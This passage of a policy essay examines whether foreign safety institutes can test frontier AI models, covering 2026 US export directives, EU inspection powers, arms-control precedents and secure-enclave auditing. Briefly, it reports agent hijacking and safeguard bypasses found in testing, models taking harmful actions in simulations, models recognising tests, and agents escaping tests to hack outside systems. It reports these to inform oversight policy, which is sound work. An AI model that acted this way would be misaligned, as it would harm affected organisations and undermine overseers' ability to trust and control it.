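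These threats are not very convincing at present. Belfield, who makes a similar argument, points out that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China. Forethought accepts that many of its suggestions look unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that those without it will be powerless. It adds that the threats need not be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States. That is probably true, but it is also the plan's main weakness for other countries, because foreign governments have less reason to pay for a share the more control Washington keeps.

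The companies would also have to agree. Forethought hopes to attract them with training runs three to ten times larger than they could otherwise expect, and would let them buy equity. Bostrom doubts that contract work would appeal to a company that can pursue AGI for itself. Belfield estimates that nationalising the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and expects that seizing them without payment would meet fierce legal resistance. He would instead gradually direct the newest chips to the partnership until independent developers had little choice but to join. Intelsat's founders had an easier task because no company owned a global satellite network in 1964.

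## Whether home states let foreign overseers test their models

Joint ownership is still a proposal, and for now foreign overseers depend on the goodwill of developers and their home governments. Britain's experience is the best evidence of how well this works. Leading developers have let its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, test models before release. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, repeats Bloomberg's description of the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

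### Testing by agreement

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute would need new legislation to demand a model. Developers have some reason to cooperate, since the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

In 2025 the institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI reported that September that the American centre had found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack, which worked about half the time, let an outsider control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse and found ways around them. Because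 the two institutes found different faults, either one alone would probably have missed some.

They were still testing the same models in the spring of 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one model that Anthropic launched on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking requests.

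At that point, American control of the models had not kept British testers out. The US government was testing Fable at the same time as they were.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order that gave the US government a claim to see new models first. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

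Developers of covered models can then give the government up to 30 days to examine them before release. The period was reportedly going to be 90 days until lobbying reduced it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any authority to make developers seek permission before they build or distribute a model, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

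Foreign overseers have more reason to worry about who gets access first. American officials see a covered model before any other "trusted partner" does, and outsiders cannot see the threshold for coverage. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the EU, whose powers to inspect models are set out in published law. The paper objects to undisclosed criteria, but not to a government examining models.

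The White House settled the details of its voluntary tests in August but did not publish the framework. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. So a developer could not look up whether giving a model to the British institute would break the terms.

### The directive of 12 June

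On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

The letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. This account comes from Anthropic, which says the government had given it only verbal evidence.

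The United States usually controls exports through published lists that every company can check. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that a particular product now needs government authorisation before export. The duty begins when the company receives the letter, and the bureau does not have to publish a general rule first. HSF Kramer says the bureau has used these letters with the chipmaker Nvidia over sales to China, and expects it to use them again when developers release new models. The firm does not say outright that the June directive was one of these letters, but the directive was similar in that it was addressed to a single company, named two products and took effect almost at once.

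American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The directive therefore covered a Canadian programmer at a bank in New York and even Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it had no system for checking customers' citizenship. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But an internet address or a payment card shows only roughly where a customer is, not their nationality. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' nationality. With that information, a developer could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. It would then lose far fewer customers, which might make the government more willing to issue such an order.

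As worded, the directive had no exception for safety testing. It barred all foreign governments' testers, including the British officials who had just spent weeks on Fable's safeguards.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a vetted group of American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had negotiated instead of going to court, so the dispute ended without a ruling on whether the directive was lawful. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent and set out in statute.

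### The EU, Canada and Japan

The EU had spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered access in early June, but the directive took it away days later. Chatham House presumed in July that the EU would now get it back.

At the time, the European Commission could only request access to models, because its powers to demand it did not begin until 2 August. Those powers might not have helped much anyway, because a developer could not obey both a Commission demand for access and an American order barring foreigners from the model. It would probably obey its home government and, if necessary, stop selling the model in Europe. RUSI reports that developers are also reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, whereas the British institute has no power to punish them for what it finds.

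European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France that June. They did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI, and nothing conclusive came of the meeting. Chatham House reports attempts there to negotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. Such a scheme could help G7 members such as Canada and Japan, but Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

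The clearest Canadian response came from Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, which sued the US government and alleged that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly harmed it. Legion wanted to use the models, not inspect them, but the directive treated both kinds of access alike. Staff at Japan's safety institute, which is similar to Britain's, could not lawfully have tested either model while the directive was in force, even if Anthropic had agreed.

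RUSI thinks episodes like this will encourage other countries to build their own models or to rely on ones with published weights, many of them Chinese. It notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. This might be an improvement for a government that mainly wants to check the models its citizens use, because it can test published weights without asking Washington or Beijing. But the government would learn nothing directly about the strongest American models, which could still threaten its computer networks.

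### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the British institute access. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American organisations did get access. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

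The company gave no public reason. According to Stan, it first offered the model only to certain American organisations and said it was working with the US government to add more partners, some of them foreign. That suggests government pressure, but two facts complicate this explanation. The British institute could test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also limited that model to selected American organisations after a US government review, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* observes. OpenAI also let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, at about the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes British evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily a monitor can detect its misbehaviour.

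Anthropic may have had its own reason for holding back the next model. The institute had reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 during testing. Investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cybersecurity tests. The pause might explain the decision, but not why American testers still got the next model, unless they were running different tests.

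Either way, British testers lost the chance to check an important result. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company warned that the simulations do not predict real-world behaviour. An outside tester could have examined whether the improvement was real or the newer model had become better at recognising a test.

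On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models too.

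The White House had only made a request, but the companies had good reason to comply. Three months earlier, the government had shut down Anthropic's best models with 90 minutes' notice. ITPro reports that Anthropic ended that dispute by tightening its safeguards and offering the US government more early access. A developer with a new model to sell would not want to risk another directive for a British test it had no duty to allow.

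### The case for testing at home first

A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a serious argument, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can show its users how to attack systems that have not yet been repaired. HSF Kramer cites a June report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. A government in that position would understandably want to fix its systems before anyone else, including an ally, ran the same searches.

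Defenders of the policy could add that every new group of testers increases the risk of a leak, and that the home state is best placed to delay a dangerous release. American testers also have classified knowledge that helps them judge some of the dangers. However, the models may be easier to steal from the companies than from outside testers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told The Guardian that the companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing the models, as Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

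The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That may explain why Washington has the power to go first, but not why Britain should wait. British testers did not always have to wait, since both governments worked on Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch.

How much harm a queue does depends mostly on the timetable. If a developer gives a model to the US government for the full 30 days and releases it the next day, Britain gets no time with it before the release. Afterwards, Britain can use the model only as a customer would, with the safeguards on. If the developer waits another week, Britain could learn a great deal, since the institute's November tests of an OpenAI model took four days. The United States could therefore keep its head start and still leave time for allies if it told developers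 to allow for this in their release plans.

Chatham House objects more broadly that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis, and so leaves the United States no better prepared for one. The 2025 tests support this, since British testers found problems that the Americans had not been looking for.

### Access since October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. It said the British institute could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House and the two companies named in the original request did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal.

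Later events support the Telegraph's account. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the system card, the developer's report on the model's tests, includes a section on testing by the British institute. The institute then tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November.

It published the results on 1 December. The test was a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which the institute had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all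 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

OpenAI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear that the results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. AISI could not have run the same test through an ordinary account. Anthropic now lets organisations apply to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity work or biomedical research, but customer access is no substitute for this kind of inspection.

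The results also mattered outside the United States. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. The institute's findings supported OpenAI's earlier rating of the model's hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level. A foreign government could therefore rely on those findings rather than on the developer's word alone, although the public report appeared about two weeks after the model's release.

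Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until the United States restored access, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, nearly six weeks from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Still, Britain recovered its access quickly and without changing any law. It had a respected institute, a close alliance with the United States and a minister who lobbied for it. A country without these advantages would be less likely to get such a decision reversed, and Britain has no guarantee against another such decision.

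### China's export rules

China also requires companies to get government authorisation before transferring some AI technologies abroad, even by licensing them to a foreign firm. Its commerce and science ministries publish a catalogue of restricted technologies, and in August 2020 they added personalised recommendation algorithms and several technologies for processing speech and text. The Trump administration was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

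The United States and China reached a framework agreement on TikTok in September 2025. Chinese officials said they would review the export of the technology and the licensing of its intellectual property. Even if ByteDance owned the algorithm and was willing to license it, it could still need the Chinese government's authorisation.

It is less clear how the catalogue applies to a frontier model's weights than to a recommendation algorithm. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their strongest models, so the American centre could test DeepSeek's models without anyone's permission. If those companies began to keep their best models private, a foreign overseer would need their consent and might also need the Chinese government's. China would then have much the same power over foreign testers as the United States has now.

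### Intellectual property, export law and company choice

Intellectual property law played only a small direct part in these disputes. Nobody appears to have used a patent, copyright or trade secret claim to deny the British institute access.

| Episode in 2026 | Intellectual property law | Export law | The developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tests of Fable 5 | Left Anthropic free to choose its testers | No restriction | Invited the institute |
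| Directive of 12 June | No direct part | Barred every foreign national | Shut the models off for Americans too |
| Mythos 5.1 | Left Anthropic free to refuse | No known order | Withheld the model and gave no public reason |
| White House request in September | Left both developers free to share or refuse | No known order, but a recent precedent | Anthropic appears to have complied |
| British tests in November | Left both developers free to choose their testers | No known restriction | Gave access again |

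If a court ruled that model weights are not intellectual property, Anthropic could still refuse to give British testers access, because it controls the computers that hold the weights. The US government could also forbid Anthropic to give them access, because export controls apply to a technology regardless of who owns it. Legal ownership does make it easier for a developer to grant access, since it could sue a tester who leaked its secrets.

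Governments also make policy to protect intellectual property. The executive order's aims include protecting American intellectual property from "foreign adversaries", according to a summary in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That concern applies much more to the Chinese distillation campaigns than to tests by an allied government, but the directive issued ten days later treated a British safety tester and a Chinese competitor the same way.

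Britain could pass a law requiring developers to let the institute test any model they sell there. Such a law would have given the institute a stronger claim to test Mythos 5.1, if Anthropic had wanted to offer that model to British customers. It would not have helped in June, when the US government had made it illegal for Anthropic to allow the testing.

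## Whether inspectors can examine a model without spreading its secrets

Developers and their home states would have less reason to turn foreign testers away if the testers could not leave with anything valuable. How hard this is to arrange depends on how much of a model the testers need to see.

### What testers miss when they can only send prompts

Most outside testers send prompts to a model and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this much. Black-box tests give evidence about the actual system, are easy to repeat, and still work after a developer changes the architecture.

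*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than the minimum access set out in the previous paper, so the two are compatible. With white-box access, meaning a full view of the model's internal workings, a tester can examine and retrain a closed model much as anyone can with published weights. The tester can also use the weights to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards.

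| Access | What the tester can do | What the owner risks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers | Distillation, if the tester can send enough prompts |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each word | More efficient distillation |
| White-box | Examine and alter the model's internal calculations | Theft of the weights, if the tester can copy them |
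| Outside-the-box | Read training records and internal test results, and question staff | Leaks of training methods |

Black-box testing has become less reliable since 2024 because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, says evaluators now need white-box access for this reason. A model may write in its reasoning that it suspects a test, or may recognise one without mentioning it. A tester with white-box access can look for the internal pattern that accompanies this suspicion, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Testers have already tried this technique, called steering, on Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

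*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported in January that outside evaluators rarely or never received training data, reasoning text or access to a model's internals, although developers rely on such information. The British and American institutes had deeper access than most evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access and calls the second "clearly within reach" for developers. The third includes white-box access, which no outside evaluator had yet piloted on a closed model. An evaluation at the third level would probably take more than 20 business days, whereas the British institute's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days.

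### The EU's powers and its duty of confidentiality

The EU's AI Act lets inspectors examine models but requires them to keep what they learn confidential. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The office must state its reasons and set a deadline.

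The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that the Commission can request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, as well as every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. As written, the rules allow as much access as advocates of white-box testing want.

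The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the test, which protects the testers' secrets. If a developer could read the questions, it could train its next model to pass them, and questions about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as one in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need to know something the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator needs to examine weights that the owner keeps secret, while the owner wants to see the evaluator's secret questions before letting anyone run them.

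Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts who test models for the Commission must accept the same duty. The Commission must assess their security before appointing them, and can dismiss them if their security lapses. It also considers whether they have worked for the developer or a competitor in the previous 12 months.

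According to *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026), the Act generally limits sensitive information to narrower audiences, who receive it under confidentiality. The public gets only a summary of a model's training content, for instance, while regulators can get technical documents. Officials can also challenge a company's claim of secrecy, which is difficult under the American laws on published safety protocols. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a company justify its secrecy claims document by document. If the Commission decides to disclose the material anyway, the company has a week to object.

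Article 78 could also help countries outside the EU, because it lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it adequately. A government too small to demand access to an American model could learn from a European inspection if it signed a confidentiality agreement and no trade agreement prohibited the sharing.

However, a duty of confidentiality does not prevent hackers from stealing a model's weights. Under the July regulation, each decision specifies how the Commission will get access, so the regulation does not settle whether the weights must stay on the developer's computers. A developer would be right to insist that they do.

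### What the Commission has done since August

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Mätzler reports that the first requests, in August, included extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risks. Later requests concerned AI agents' escapes from tests during the summer. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient.

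*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies.

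There is no public sign that the AI Office has used Article 92 to evaluate a leading closed model, so the Commission's ability to examine one without leaking anything is untested. In an open letter, several European organisations urge the Commission to move on to evaluations, because the Act's strictest duties otherwise depend on what developers say about themselves.

The Act may also have a gap, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, though people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment. If the exemption is broad, the Commission could have extensive powers over models on sale but much weaker powers over stronger models that developers use only internally.

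### Managed access in chemical inspections

Arms-control inspectors have dealt with commercial secrets for decades. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit ordinary chemical plants, whose owners worry about revealing their processes.

The convention's strictest procedure is the challenge inspection, which one member can request at any site in another member's territory. It relies on managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that let inspectors answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. Suppose that a country suspects a foreign pesticide plant of making nerve agent:

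1. The country sends its request to the OPCW. The executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority.
2. Inspectors travel to the country and negotiate the boundary of the site with the host government. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival.
3. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering all of them.
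4. The host can limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the convention's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. OPCW instruments can work in a "blinded" mode that reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so inspectors do not learn the recipe for the pesticide.
5. If the host covers a machine, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the machine has nothing to do with the suspicion. It might lift part of the cover, for example.
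6. The inspectors report the relevant facts and how much access they got, so other members will know if the host hid too much.

Under a separate Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs, and it classifies sensitive material at three levels. Staff see only what their work requires, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If someone leaks information, the director-general investigates and can discipline them. In serious cases, the director-general can also waive the person's immunity so that a national court can hear the matter. But the organisation itself is not liable under the annex for leaks by its staff, so a company might be able to sue only the inspector, who is unlikely to have enough money to cover a large loss.

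### The record of inspections and leaks

By the early 2020s the OPCW had carried out about 4,000 routine inspections of industrial sites. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an inspector leaking a company's trade secret. Companies might keep such a leak quiet, but they would have good reason to complain to their governments, and the chemical industry has continued to support the system.

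The OPCW has had other security problems. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack its wireless network from a car parked nearby. In 2020 an investigation found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over the OPCW's inquiry into a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Neither case involved industrial secrets, but an AI inspectorate would probably also be a target for foreign intelligence services, and staff who disagreed with a finding might leak documents.

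No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access works when a government has something to hide. The US law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it does not allow samples to leave the country for analysis.

American chemical manufacturers nevertheless helped design the inspection rules and lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. They had a commercial reason to support it, because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. The EU's large market gives it similar leverage over AI developers.

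Chemical inspectors can compare a sample with a list of known chemicals, but no such list exists for a model's dangerous abilities. AI testers often have to look at unexpected behaviour and think of new questions, which is difficult if the model's owner has agreed to reveal only the answers to the original questions.

### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a complete draft. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that no redrafting would fix it. The talks collapsed, and in December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

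Drug companies had campaigned against parts of the protocol for years. Their American trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits but was more willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions. Its fear of losing trade secrets was more reasonable than the equivalent fear about chemicals. A company may spend years developing a microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and a competitor with a living sample could grow more of it, much as someone who obtained a model's weights could copy them.

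Mahley did say that the draft would endanger confidential business information. But he gave it as one reason among several:

- The United States believed that inspectors would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and a weapons laboratory can be small.
- Inspectors might learn about American defences against biological weapons. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret projects, including one in which the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercial parts.
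- Some countries wanted to use the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment.

Industry's fears were probably not the decisive cause. PhRMA had made the same objections under President Clinton, whose government stayed in the talks. The draft also met many of those objections by letting the host government control what inspectors could see on a routine visit. European governments with large drug industries were ready to work from the text. The main changes in 2001 were a new American administration, sceptical of such treaties, and a complete draft it had to decide on.

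Still, the industry may have done more damage indirectly. Its lobbying helped weaken the visits, which let American officials argue more convincingly that the protocol would not catch anyone. AI negotiators could make the same mistake if they protected developers' secrets so thoroughly that inspectors could no longer learn much.

### What a secure enclave does

Engineers hope to avoid this trade-off by having a computer examine the secret for the inspector. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's operating system cannot read it.

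The chip also calculates a hash of the software in the enclave. This short string of characters changes if anybody alters the software. The chip signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, so someone in another country can check which program is running without visiting the machine. This is called remote attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to run safety tests inside an enclave. Neither the developer nor the auditor has to reveal its secrets to the other, and the enclave releases a single overall result.

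### One inspection request from start to finish

Suppose Japan's safety institute wants to know whether an American developer's model can find flaws in the software that controls water plants. The institute has written 200 test tasks that it wants to keep secret, and the developer wants to keep its model's weights secret. They could use the method in *Attestable Audits* as follows.

The two sides first agree on what the enclave will output, in this case the number of tasks the model completes. They also agree on the basic software, which both can read in advance. The developer then starts the enclave on a machine in the United States, so the weights never cross a border.

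The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can lock a file with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the enclave, can unlock it. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and the software's fingerprint. The institute in Tokyo checks the signature with the chipmaker's public key and compares the fingerprint with the one for the software it has read. If somebody had added a line of code to send the tasks to the developer, the fingerprints would not match.

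The developer now encrypts the weights with the enclave's public key and uploads them. The institute does the same with the tasks and a program to grade the answers. The enclave decrypts the files, runs the model on each task and grades the results. Suppose the model completes 62 of the 200 tasks.

The enclave publishes the score of 62 with a signed statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the weights, the tasks and the grading program. It then shuts down and erases its memory. The institute gets the score without seeing the weights, and the developer has not seen the tasks. A regulator in Nairobi could also check the signature instead of taking either side's word for the score.

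The developer could still cheat by uploading a weaker model than the one it sells. Preventing this would require the developer to serve its customers from enclaves as well, so that customers could check that the fingerprint of the model they use matches that of the audited one. *Attestable Audits* includes a step that links each answer a user receives to the audited model.

### What enclaves have not yet proved

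*Attestable Audits* tested its method on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that is openly available and much smaller than a frontier model. The audit works only with smaller models, so the enclave first quantises the weights, storing each number less precisely to save memory. The compressed copy should behave much like the original, but an inspector may need the original to tell whether a model is just above or just below a danger threshold. Newer AI chips have their own enclave features and can hold much larger models, but a frontier model runs across many chips, and every connection between them needs protection too.

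A more serious problem is that the developer usually owns the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail on enclaves in current Intel and AMD processors. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic and recovered secret keys, including the ones that sign attestations. With those keys, a dishonest developer could read the institute's tasks or forge the score of 62. The attack requires physical access, so the parties could keep the machine in a third party's building or monitor it with cameras and seals, but these are traditional arms control methods that enclaves were supposed to make less necessary.

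An inspector also learns little from a single score. The model might have failed 138 tasks because it lacked the ability, because it recognised the test, or because a tool in the enclave was broken. The inspector would need to read transcripts to find out which. The enclave could release a few transcripts, or run white-box tests itself and report the results, but somebody would have to decide beforehand how much it could reveal. The method suits a routine check with a settled test better than a first investigation of a new model.

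### Cryptographic proofs about a computation

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chipmaker or the machine. It shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which hides them and prevents the developer from changing them later. When an inspector sends a prompt, the developer returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The inspector can check the proof without seeing the weights.

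This would stop a developer from secretly substituting a safer model during a test. But the inspector learns no more about the model's behaviour than from an ordinary black-box test, and in the simplest version the developer sees the prompts. In principle, a developer could also prove the result of a white-box test if the two sides agreed on the exact calculation.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. The zkLLM system, which researchers at the University of Waterloo presented in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, though the proof was under 200 kilobytes. Frontier models are probably far larger, and a model that attacks a simulated network for five hours makes an enormous number of passes. For now, inspectors could use such proofs to spot-check a few answers, but not to verify a whole test of this kind.

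### Testing rooms and embedded evaluators

The oldest solution is for inspectors to work on the developer's premises, using a computer without an internet connection. Staff check any notes before an inspector takes them out of the building. Inspectors can read full transcripts, try white-box methods and change their questions after an odd result. This requires no new technology, and the weights stay where they are. However, inspectors still remember what they saw, and training methods can be short enough to memorise.

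The AI Office is considering a more ambitious version called "embedded evaluation". Independent evaluators would have the same kind of access as an employee to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announced an online workshop on the idea for January 2027. Embedded evaluation might catch problems that a four-day test would miss, such as an agent that misbehaves only while doing the company's own research.

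The office's questions for the workshop show how much remains undecided. The office asks which models and records evaluators should see, who would settle disputes about scope, and on what grounds a developer could redact or delay a report. It also asks whether a report should state what the developer removed and whether the removals affect the conclusions. Chemical inspectors already report how much access they received, and a similar rule for AI would let a foreign government judge how far to rely on a finding.

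Some developers have an interest in settling these rules. Google supported the work for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on 39 experts. But a developer's agreement may not be enough for a foreign evaluator. An order like the American directive of June 2026 would bar a Japanese tester from using the model even in a guarded room in California. An enclave might avoid this restriction, because a tester in Tokyo would receive only a score, but no government has yet said whether it would count that as access.

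## What patent pools for medicines achieved and what an AI pool could cover

Guarded rooms and enclaves make it less risky for an owner to let inspectors in, but the owner still has to agree unless a law compels access. Drug companies have faced a similar choice since 2010, when an organisation began asking them to share their patents with manufacturers in poorer countries. Their record is the best available evidence of what owners will share voluntarily, and with whom.

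### How the Medicines Patent Pool works

A patent pool licenses several owners' patents together on standard terms. Unitaid, a global health agency, set up the Medicines Patent Pool to make new HIV drugs affordable in poorer countries, and the pool later expanded to other essential medicines. It negotiates a licence with the patent owner and grants sublicences to generic manufacturers, which make and sell cheaper versions.

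Menghaney and Baker (2026), in *MPP–Roche Voluntary Licence*, analyse a recent agreement. On 18 May the Swiss company Roche licensed baloxavir, a single-dose flu treatment, to the pool. Suppose a company in Bangladesh wants to make it:

1. The company shows the pool that it can meet the manufacturing standards of the World Health Organization (WHO) or a strict national regulator. Roche may reject it only for failing the agreed criteria.
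2. If the company asks, Roche supplies a package of know-how that includes the formula, the manufacturing process and the testing methods. Roche also provides up to 650 free tablets, so that the company can compare its copy with the original.
3. The company must apply to at least one regulator for approval within 36 months, and cannot sell in a country before that country approves the drug or waives the requirement.
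4. It may sell in 129 low- and middle-income countries. It may also sell anywhere else that Roche has no patent in force, which rules out China and the EU.
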